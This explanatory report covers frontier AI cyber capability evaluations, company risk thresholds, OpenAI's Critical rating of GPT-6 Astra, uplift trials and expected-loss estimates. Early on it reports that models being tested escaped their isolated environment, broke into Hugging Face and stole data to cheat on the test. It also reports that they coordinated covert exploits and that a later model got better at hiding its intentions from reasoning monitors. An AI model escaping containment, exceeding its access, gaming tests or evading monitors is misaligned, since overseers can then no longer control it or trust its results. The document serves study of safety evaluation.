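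By July 2026, AI systems had carried out an intrusion from start to finish, although no criminal or government had asked them to. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says it happened during a hacking test that OpenAI was running in an isolated environment. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet, gained wider permissions and moved between machines. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident later led OpenAI to test its models with decoy targets.

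OpenAI had warning signs before the intrusion. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Weeks before the intrusion, they used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI noticed only after this caused an outage, then fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the intrusion.

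Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework does not account for this case. Their estimate of frequency depends on whether attackers find a tool attractive, but here no attacker adopted a tool. An ability that a model showed in a test led directly to a real break-in because the test environment did not contain the model.

The case is weaker evidence about how much damage AI attackers would do, because the models were trying to get test answers, not to make money or commit sabotage. AI also helped the defenders at Hugging Face, who used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

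### A result that no person had reached

All these examples involve skills that some people already have. In December 2026, two AI companies announced a security finding for which no human standard existed.

Cryptography protects bank transactions, messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of unreleased models had independently led researchers at each company to mathematical weaknesses that had always existed in some of the cryptographic algorithms used to secure the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms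 in current use.

Nobody could have predicted this discovery from a human baseline. To build one, researchers need people who have completed the task, and nobody was known to have found these weaknesses. Every earlier model would have scored zero, the same as the best human experts. Models' strong results in research mathematics did suggest that such a discovery was becoming more likely, but they could not show which algorithms would turn out to be weak, or when.

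The discovery also did not determine how much harm would follow. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Publishing a working method on the first day would have made the danger far greater without changing the models' ability. The case supports Lukošiūtė and Swanda here, because the outcome depends on who else finds the weaknesses and how quickly organizations replace the affected algorithms.

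The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics that does not have the newly found weaknesses. Cryptographers designed them to withstand future quantum computers. An executive order in June had given US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

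Switching to new encryption quickly matters even before anyone can break the old encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose an adversary records an agency's traffic from now on, the contents stay sensitive for ten years, and an attack on the old encryption becomes practical at the end of 2031. If the agency switches in mid-2027, the adversary can read about seven months of traffic. If the agency waits until the end of 2035, the adversary can read nine years of it.

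The replacements may not be permanent either. Days before the joint announcement, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the new standards use. The company said the attack had no practical effect on today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods. The US standards agency NIST (2026) assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes that organizations should judge their readiness by how easily they can swap one algorithm for another rather than by their confidence in any single algorithm.

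### Biology tests and laboratory work

Biology offers a useful comparison because causing harm there takes much more than written knowledge. An attack on a computer network can take place entirely online, while biological work needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill.

CSIS cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that, by 2025, leading models had exceeded expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests and did better than experts on some questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment.

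Trials with nonexperts had more mixed results. In one study, nonexperts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for a virology task, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds means less than 4.7 times the chance of success. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be about 34%. If 50% had succeeded, it would be about 82%.

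That study measured writing, not laboratory work. A separate trial of mid-2025 models had 153 participants carry out the work in a laboratory. It found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage task.

The studies suggest that a large advantage on written tests can shrink or disappear in lab work. They do not prove that AI made no difference. If half of the 153 people had AI and it doubled the completion rate from 5% to 10%, the trial would probably miss the effect. The models tested are also more than a year old.

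Experts may gain more from AI than beginners. In August 2026, researchers reported using AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. The work required specialists, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS concludes that AI may considerably strengthen a well-equipped laboratory while leaving a novice far from the same result. A single human-level score doesn't reflect that difference because it measures only the model, not the person using it.

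### Whether waiting for field evidence is too late

Field evidence arrives after the harm has started, so a government that waits for it before acting may lose the time it needs to respond. Lukošiūtė and Swanda discuss this objection themselves. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, and a change in technology can suddenly make an impractical attack worthwhile. Broad testing can therefore give early warning even if most of the abilities it detects never cause harm.

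Lukošiūtė and Swanda agree that their framework is incomplete, but answer that researchers have limited time and must choose what to study. As a caution, they point to adversarial examples, which are images altered so subtly that people see nothing wrong but a computer misreads them. A 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, yet they describe a striking absence of documented cases in which criminals used the mathematical version of the technique to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

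The warning time in cybersecurity is now short enough to favor acting on test results. In AISI's tests, open-weight models were only four to seven months behind restricted ones. A company that needs six months to replace a vulnerable system might just finish before open-weight models catch up if it starts when a restricted model first shows the ability. If it waits until exploited flaws appear in a catalog, it will almost certainly be late.

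Anthropic has changed its disclosure rules for this reason. It normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. From January 2027, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, but Anthropic finds that other people and models increasingly discover the same flaws. The shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers who already have thousands of open reports, and Anthropic accepts that some flaws, such as those in critical infrastructure, will take longer to fix.

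Officials are also basing plans on forecasts. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, a prediction that could be wrong.

A precaution can be worth taking even when an attack is uncertain. Suppose it costs $2 million and would halve the damage from an attack that would otherwise cost $100 million. It is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 4%. A test alone cannot establish that probability, but it can give good reason to think the chance is no longer negligible.

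Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument is most useful for choosing which precautions to take. In the phishing case, attacks dropped when criminals lost their free web domains. A planner who looked only at what models could do might have concentrated instead on making them refuse to write deceptive emails.

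## Thresholds that name dangerous cyber capabilities

AI developers usually decide how to protect a model by testing what it can do, without waiting for evidence of harm. They set out their rules in safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has one. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a February report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares six companies' cyber thresholds, none of which mentions AGI.

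### From a threat scenario to safeguards

A framework turns a feared event into a set of protections in five steps:

1. **Threat scenario.** The company describes who might attack, what they would attack and how. For Astra, OpenAI considered an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars.
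2. **Threshold.** The company works out which stages of the attack are hardest today, and names the ability that would make them easy.
3. **Tests.** Staff and outside specialists measure whether the model has that ability.
4. **Decision.** Someone with authority weighs the results. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on the safeguards and the company's leadership decides.
5. **Safeguards.** The company applies the protections that the framework requires, or holds the model back until it can.

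The choice of ability in the second step matters a great deal. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a criminal group succeeds 90% of the time at four of them but only 5% of the time at writing the exploit, so the whole attack succeeds about 3.3% of the time. A model that made one of the easy stages certain to succeed would raise the overall rate to 3.6%, while one that raised the exploit stage to 90% would raise it to 59%. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends finding an attack's bottlenecks and concentrating safeguards there.

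Which stages of a cyberattack are difficult changes over time, because attackers find new techniques and defenders fix old weaknesses. A company that never revised its scenarios could end up guarding a stage that is no longer difficult for attackers.

### Six companies' thresholds

The table summarizes the thresholds as of February 2026. Microsoft also has Low and Medium levels, which cover activities such as gathering public information and partly automating simple phishing. OpenAI used the same two conditions for Critical when it assessed Astra that summer.

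| Company and level | What the model can do | Attacker or target named |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Give "material uplift," beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | A moderately skilled person, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits | None |
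| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over a company-sized network from start to finish | A network protected according to best practice |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | Popular software that follows best practice |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams | Individuals and companies |
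| Microsoft, High | Give "meaningful uplift" in creating and carrying out highly disruptive attacks | A low-to-medium skilled attacker |
| Microsoft, Critical | Give "meaningful uplift" in finding and exploiting major flaws, or make new strategies possible against hardened targets | A low-skilled attacker, or for new strategies a well-funded expert |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger operations, for example by automating whole attacks or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | For whole attacks, "reasonably hardened" targets |
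| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Many hardened critical systems for zero-days, hardened targets for attacks |

Most of these texts are concerned with a model that can help people who lack the skill for a serious attack, or one that can carry out an attack without a person guiding it. The Forum calls these two capabilities the core of an emerging consensus, but companies differ in emphasis. Amazon and Microsoft specify the kind of person who gets help, while OpenAI and Meta mostly describe what a system can do alone.

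The two ideas correspond to different dangers. Help to non-experts increases the number of people who can carry out attacks. Autonomy removes the limit on how many operators a group has and how long they can work, the human limit that Gubrud worried about in 1997. A model could cross one threshold without the other. One that explained every step of an attack would help novices a great deal, even if it could do nothing by itself. A fully autonomous system would not help novices if only one intelligence agency had access to it.

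Meta's fraud threshold is unusual. Karnofsky had left fraud off his list because banks could adapt before losses grew very large. The two positions differ on how quickly defenders respond, and testing the model cannot measure that.

### How people remain in the comparison

Amazon and Microsoft compare what a person can do with and without the model, whereas definitions of AGI compare the model with a person. A phrase like "low-skilled actor" sets the baseline. The less the person knows, the more the model has to supply, so two companies that assume different skill levels could disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold. Amazon's example of undergraduate-level knowledge makes the baseline more specific, though undergraduates vary too.

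OpenAI's Critical level does not name an attacker, but it becomes harder to reach as defenders improve. The model has to break into "hardened" targets, which engineers have given extra protections, and find flaws that the makers missed. A model that could break into a hardened browser in 2026 might fail against one from 2030, even if its skill compared with a typical hacker stayed the same. For a security planner, this is an advantage over a fixed human baseline, because the damage a model can do depends on the defenses in place.

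The Forum observes that frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally contain little about skilled, well-funded groups, which can do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception because it includes help to experts. OpenAI's Critical level also covers such groups because it applies no matter who uses the model.

OpenAI still uses explicit human baselines in its biology tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a test in which models look for mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score of 36.4% as a warning level. Astra scored 48.4%. On another laboratory test, the warning level was 54%, based on the results of 19 PhD scientists, and Astra scored 41.4%.

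OpenAI's automated cyber tests don't need such baselines because success is usually clearly defined, for example as the model getting its own code to run on the target. Evaluators don't have to judge whether the model is as good as an average professional.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gave that rating to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including Sol, Astra's predecessor. On August 6, after several days of testing Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it announced this the next day.

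The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming the model is safe. OpenAI tightened its controls while still gathering evidence. It required isolated test environments and restricted network access, strengthened protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new rules. Automatic monitors checked the model's reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, including during training, and could alert people, who could stop it.

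After the intrusion at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back some larger runs for future versions longer than that and restarted one of them on August 28. Twenty-five days after the first warning, on September 1, it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

#### What the tests measured

OpenAI combined automated tests with longer trials on real software. The table gives results for Astra and Sol, including one set of tests by the security company Irregular:

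| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SRE-Bench, best of four tries | Work out how 19 programs, in 262 compiled versions, function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
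| Sandbox Bench | Break through 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. The model makes five attempts at each of 41 flaws and can demonstrate up to 16 abilities per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary programs. If it achieves the last of these in any attempt, it gets full marks for that flaw. Otherwise, its score is the number of different abilities it demonstrated, divided by 16. The final result is the average score across all the flaws.

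Astra could therefore have earned a perfect score while failing some attempts. If each attempt independently had a 56% chance of success, a model would have about an even chance of scoring 100% on the whole benchmark. The failed attempts may not matter much to an attacker who can retry.

The larger problem was that Astra might have seen the answers in training. In one task, OpenAI gave the model a flaw from 2023 to exploit. The model failed, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI concluded that Astra's benchmark results might be inflated.

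OpenAI responded by building a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra again succeeded much more often than Sol, while producing far less text. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits. Astra could not have memorized these flaws, so their discovery and use are better evidence for the Critical rating than the perfect score.

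#### What the experts contributed

OpenAI's experts then set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it the source code, common research tools, access to the web and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends, because the threshold concerns what a model can do without human help. If an expert and the model had worked together, as they would in ordinary research, a success would not show which of them had supplied the crucial idea.

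Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which it did after another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

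Checking the results mattered as much as the supervision. An automated grader might have recorded the first browser attack as a complete success, but it took experts to see that the target was weaker than the version people use.

#### The outside tester's result

Irregular found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Astra's successful attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in FrontierCyber. Astra's success rate at evading detection was 52%, compared with 51% for Sol.

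This looks like a disagreement about the word "hardened," on which OpenAI's threshold depends. Part of it may come from differences in the tests, since Irregular had different targets and worked without public internet access. "Fully hardened" may also be a stricter standard than "hardened." OpenAI's two long trials succeeded against well-protected software, but two targets are not obviously "many." The other tests add breadth, since at least nine of Astra's ten successes on Sandbox Bench involved zero-days. But OpenAI does not depend on that software for its security, so those successes are weak evidence about hardened systems.

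The Critical rating was therefore a cautious judgment, and a stricter reader could have kept Astra at High on the same evidence. Given what the model had done to an official browser release, wrongly rating it High would probably have done more harm than adding some unnecessary safeguards.

A later government test supports the rating. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route. Astra got through in every completed run, with its cyber safeguards turned off, while Sol never did. The test addressed complete attacks, the second condition for Critical, more directly than OpenAI's trials on single pieces of software. The result also suggests that the line between High and Critical separated two models with different capabilities.

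### What the Critical rating changed

OpenAI planned both for people misusing Astra and for Astra taking actions that nobody had authorized. The Hugging Face intrusion happened in the second way, which a framework that considered only criminals would not have covered.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber prompts written to trick models into helping, compared with 59% for Sol. Because some prompts still get through, OpenAI adds automatic filters. A fast program first checks whether a conversation concerns hacking or biology. If it does, a slower model reads the response and can block it. Accounts that look risky get a version of Astra that refuses more requests.

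OpenAI used automated attacks to search for ways around these protections. The attacks used an estimated 200,000 hours of processor time for the tested model alone. OpenAI found some new ways around the protections and added fixes. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

A separate monitor guards against unauthorized actions by checking Astra's reasoning and behavior while the model uses tools for customers. The monitor can pause or end a task, but OpenAI warns that a harmful action may happen first because the monitor runs alongside the model. It also cannot automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's API.

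OpenAI allows the most sensitive uses only for people and organizations it has checked. Its Daybreak program has levels of access, including Daybreak Blue, which is meant for defensive work. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real) with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, it completed only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests.

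OpenAI still released a model that crossed the highest threshold, but changed the conditions because the model had crossed it, from how the company trained the model to which customers could use which abilities.

#### What GPT-6.2 adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rated both new models Critical for cybersecurity, the top level. Eight weeks earlier, in September, it had rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, only High.

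GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released after rating it High for AI self-improvement, a separate threshold in the same framework. A rating like this gives the kind of specific warning that Narayanan and Kapoor said definitions of AGI do not provide.

Both new models were easier than earlier ones to trick into helping with dangerous requests, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at hiding its intentions from monitors that read only its reasoning. Mowshowitz doubts that such monitoring will help much when it matters most, but he accepts that monitors that also see a model's actions can still catch particular attempts.

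The cyber rating doesn't show any of this, because "Critical" is its highest level. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same label even if one is much more dangerous or much harder to control. Once models reach the top of a scale, planners need to pay more attention to safeguard tests than to the rating.

### Undefined words

Critics can fairly object that words like "significant," "meaningful" and "material" do not refer to an agreed amount. The Frontier Model Forum admits this about its own members' thresholds, and adds that companies do not agree on what counts as security best practice. For example, if 4% of novices can complete an attack without a model and 8% can with it, one company could correctly call that a doubling and another a rise of four percentage points. They could still disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

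The number of novices AI helps also matters. If AI raised each novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, each would still almost certainly fail, but the expected number of successful attacks among 10,000 novices who tried would rise from 10 to 50. The Forum leaves open whether a threshold should count this cumulative effect or only the help given to a single attacker.

Levels can also overlap. A model that gave a low-skilled person meaningful help in finding zero-day exploits for a destructive attack would fit both Microsoft's High and Critical levels. OpenAI's levels differ mainly in degree. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Sol, which OpenAI rated High, could already find and exploit high-impact zero-days in several real systems. Sol presumably fell short of Critical in how many systems it could attack and how well protected they were.

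Companies can reply that some vagueness is useful. A precise rule, such as "exploits 12 of 20 named programs," would be easy to check, but a developer could train a model to fall just short, and the list of programs would soon be out of date. Broad wording lets the people in charge respond to dangers the rule's writers did not foresee.

That is a good reason to keep the threshold itself broad, but OpenAI could still state before testing starts which products count as hardened and how many successes count as "many." It could then change the list for each new model. Acting when it cannot rule out a capability also limits the harm from vague wording, because doubts about a definition then lead to more caution.

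### Companies that judge themselves

OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. A company in this position can lower a rating by reading a word narrowly or by leaving out a difficult test. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its reasoning. It keeps the full report on Astra's safeguards internal, partly because the report contains details that could help attackers.

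The company chose the higher rating for Astra, although its outside tester had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The rating delayed a valuable product and made it less convenient to use, so choosing it is some evidence of good faith. But a Critical rating is also an advertisement for how powerful a model is, and a company further behind its rivals might decide differently.

Governments provide a partial check. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says OpenAI showed the US government its release plans and the models' abilities in advance. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. AISI also tested Astra on Zero Energy, but published the test three months after the model's release.

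Outside audits could go further than these checks. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests it described, reported the bad results along with the good ones, and did not release a model before its safeguards were ready. But judging whether Astra's targets were really hardened takes security experts with access to the model. An audit would do more to settle that question if the auditors could repeat some of the tests and publish any disagreement. If the company chose and paid its own auditor, the auditor's independence would depend heavily on the terms of the contract.

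### Tests that models outgrow

OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used for the High level, an internal set of capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark called CVE-Bench, because models were scoring close to the maximum. ExploitBench may not be useful for much longer, since Astra scored 100% on it even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer."

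A saturated test can still help a developer decide when to tighten controls. If a model passes every test below a threshold, the developer can no longer rule out the capability, and under OpenAI's approach that is enough to require stricter controls. But once the tests are saturated, it is hard to tell how much more dangerous the next model is.

Researchers publish new software flaws every month, so a developer can keep replacing old test tasks with ones that a model cannot have seen in training. Real products also set a harder standard than invented puzzles, because engineers keep improving them. FrontierCyber can still measure further progress, since Astra fails 140 of its 226 challenges.

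Replacing tasks makes it harder to track progress, though. Irregular first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%. In the comparison with Astra, the same model solved 34 of 226, or 15%. Different challenges and a different test setup may each explain part of the change. Comparing Astra's 38% with Sol's original 10% would exaggerate the improvement, so testers need to rerun the older model whenever they change the test.

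### Abilities that defenders need

Defenders and attackers both need skill at finding flaws, so a threshold based on that skill can restrict the people who would make software safer. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder defenders more at first than it ultimately wanted, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

Defenders can lose access to proof-of-concept exploits, which help overloaded maintainers decide which flaws to fix first. Astra almost never provides these exploits to users with standard access.

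The companies have responded mainly with access programs. Besides Daybreak Blue, OpenAI has Daybreak Red, a level for more advanced work. A specialized model available through it, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. In November the company introduced a successor, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes while staying within the limits researchers set.

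This is better than giving everyone the same access or giving no one access, but it depends on choosing the right people. OpenAI's list of threats includes attackers who take over a trusted user's account, and the company requires individual users of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security. Volunteers who maintain a small but widely used program may be slower to apply than a large security company.

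Meta's Cyber 2 threshold depends on defenders as well as the model. It applies when a model can find and exploit flaws before defenders can patch them, so the same model could fall below the threshold if patching became faster. This comes closer to measuring danger, but evaluators have to estimate how fast defenders work as well as how capable the model is. The backlog of repairs from Project Glasswing suggests that defenders are currently slow.

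Access limits also work only while other developers' models are behind. AISI measured a gap of four or five months for two open-weight models on short cyber tasks. If the same gap held for Astra's abilities, anyone could download a comparable model by about January or February 2027. The delay may be longer because Astra's skills are harder to copy than the ones those tasks test. Defenders with early access should still plan on having only months to find and repair the most serious flaws.

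## Thresholds based on uplift, risk or computing power

OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do. It leaves out how much a particular group of attackers would gain from the model and how much damage they would cause. Three other kinds of threshold use different quantities:

- An uplift threshold is an amount by which a model improves what people can do, compared with the tools they already had.
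- A risk threshold is a probability of harm, or an expected amount of it.
- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power, usually the total that a developer uses to train a model.

Measuring uplift or risk takes much more information than testing a model's abilities, while measuring computing power takes much less.

### Comparing people with and without a model

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations within a month in early 2025. This looks like a large uplift, but nobody knows how much the criminal could have done without AI.

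A controlled trial can answer that question for a group of people by giving everyone the same task but letting only some of them use the model. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, paired them by experience, and randomly chose who in each pair could use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a test network. The AI group used Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, and the others could not use any language model. Experts scored the severity of each valid finding from 1 to 8. Yu and colleagues also ran the same AI system once without a person.

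| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people or runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13 | 56.5 | |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Attacked targets outside the permitted scope | 2 | 15 | 1 |

The size of the uplift depends on the measure. AI multiplied the mean score by 2.5 and the median score by 4.3, so the model would cross a threshold set at a threefold improvement if the median were used, but not the mean. The share of people who got into the internal network rose by 50 percentage points, from 15% to 65%. With only 20 people in each group, the true gain could plausibly be between about 24 and 76 points.

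The AI system alone scored higher than the average person using it, but it did not get into the internal network. Testing only the model could therefore have missed the most worrying result, which appeared when people and AI worked together. But that comparison rests on one run, and a system that gets in 65% of the time still has a 35% chance of failing any single run.

An uplift figure also needs context. CSIS recommends recording six things in any test of a dangerous capability, which the trial can illustrate:

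| What to record | In this trial |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome | An intruder gets into the internal network |
| The actor, and what they already have | One person with penetration testing experience and eight hours |
| The bottleneck that AI weakens | Moving from the exposed outer network to the machines behind it |
| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required skill | Success rises from 15% to 65% in the same time, with no measure of concealment |
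| The human work and physical constraints that remain | People intervened 1,131 times, most often to direct the next step |
| The benefit to defense | Potentially large, since penetration testers find flaws so that owners can fix them |

CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder with some rungs missing. AI can supply some of the missing resources, such as computer code or advice on a failed experiment, but not others, such as laboratory materials. Different groups start with different resources, so an uplift threshold has to name the group it applies to.

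### Fixing the amount in advance

Jackson and colleagues found a few developers that had quantified uplift. The AI company Magic set its cyber threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. In a 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that figure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

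Amazon's framework uses the phrase "material uplift" without giving a number. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) turned the phrase into a rule for an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the study, 527 people with limited scientific training wrote plans for fictional attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. One group had a model, another had ordinary internet tools, and a third wrote plans without the model, then used it to revise them.

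Gupta and colleagues decided before the study what would count as material uplift. The model had to improve at least one graded measure, such as technical accuracy, both for new plans and for revised ones. Each improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after correction for the number of measures, and had to be at least 10% of the measure's range.

Only the radiological results met this uplift rule. A threshold based only on matching experts would have flagged all four domains, because in each one experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in at least 19% of the plans, well above the study's 10% cutoff. The two measures probably gave different results because people without the model could already find much of the same information. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in repeat tests.

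Fixing a numerical threshold in advance makes the result harder to reinterpret afterward, but a rule based on statistical significance puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects danger. Suppose a trial has 50 people in each group, and 10% succeed without AI and 20% with it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from about −4 to 24. Under a rule like Amazon's, this result would not count as material uplift, although the trial cannot rule out a gain of 24 points. A developer could avoid the threshold by running a small trial. OpenAI's precautionary approach to Astra would be safer here.

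### The baseline for marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk that a model adds to what already exists. Jackson and colleagues warn that companies often compare a new model with earlier AI systems, which can make growing danger look acceptable. Suppose a company's limit is an uplift of 5 percentage points, and each new model raises attackers' success rate by 3 points over the last. No model crosses the limit, but five models raise the success rate by 15 points.

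Comparing every model with people who have no AI avoids this gradual drift, but that comparison is becoming less realistic. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, 159 of whom had used language models for it in the past year. Evaluators could report both comparisons, using the one without AI to track the total change and the one with existing AI to judge what one more release would add.

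### Trials that take too long

Uplift trials can be too slow to keep up with new AI models. Amazon's study invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, and experts graded each plan four to six times. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then by the end of a six-month trial, the newest models can handle tasks about three times as long as the tested model can.

Cyber trials can be much faster. Each participant in the trial by Yu and colleagues needed only eight hours of testing, and paying all 40 cost 40,000 yuan. Researchers can also reuse the results of participants without AI when they test the next model, provided that the task stays the same. Giving participants several models, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did, makes a result less dependent on one product, but none of these measures removes the delay completely.

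The Amazon study has another limitation that more speed would not fix. The experts could only estimate how likely the plans were to succeed, because nobody carried them out.

### From uplift to expected loss

A risk estimate combines uplift with how often people attack and how much each attack costs:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

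In an invented example, criminals make 40 serious attempts a year against large companies. They succeed 5% of the time, and each success costs $200 million. AI then raises the number of attempts to 100 and the success rate to 6%. If companies also repair their software faster, the success rate falls to 3%.

| Situation | Attempts | Success rate | Expected loss | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
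| Without AI | 40 | 5% | $400 million | |
| With AI | 100 | 6% | $1.2 billion | $800 million |
| With AI and faster repair | 100 | 3% | $600 million | $200 million |

Suppose a government will tolerate an added loss of up to $500 million. The same model, with the same test scores, exceeds that limit only if repairs are slow.

Most of the added loss comes from criminals making more attempts. If they still made 40, raising the success rate from 5% to 6% would add $80 million. A test that measured only how often the model's attacks succeeded would miss most of the increase.

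The loss also depends on when repairs are made. If the success rate stays at 6% for six months before falling to 3%, the first year's loss is $900 million and the added loss is exactly $500 million.

The government also has to decide whether to limit the total loss or the added loss. The model would exceed a $500 million cap on the total loss in both cases. And if companies would have repaired their software faster even without AI, the baseline should be lower. With a success rate of 2.5%, the loss without AI would be $200 million, so the model would add $400 million with fast repair instead of $200 million.

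An average can also hide rare disasters. A 1% chance of a $40 billion loss has the same expected cost as the $400 million baseline, but a government might be much less willing to accept it. xAI's framework deals with such events separately by defining catastrophic misuse as causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

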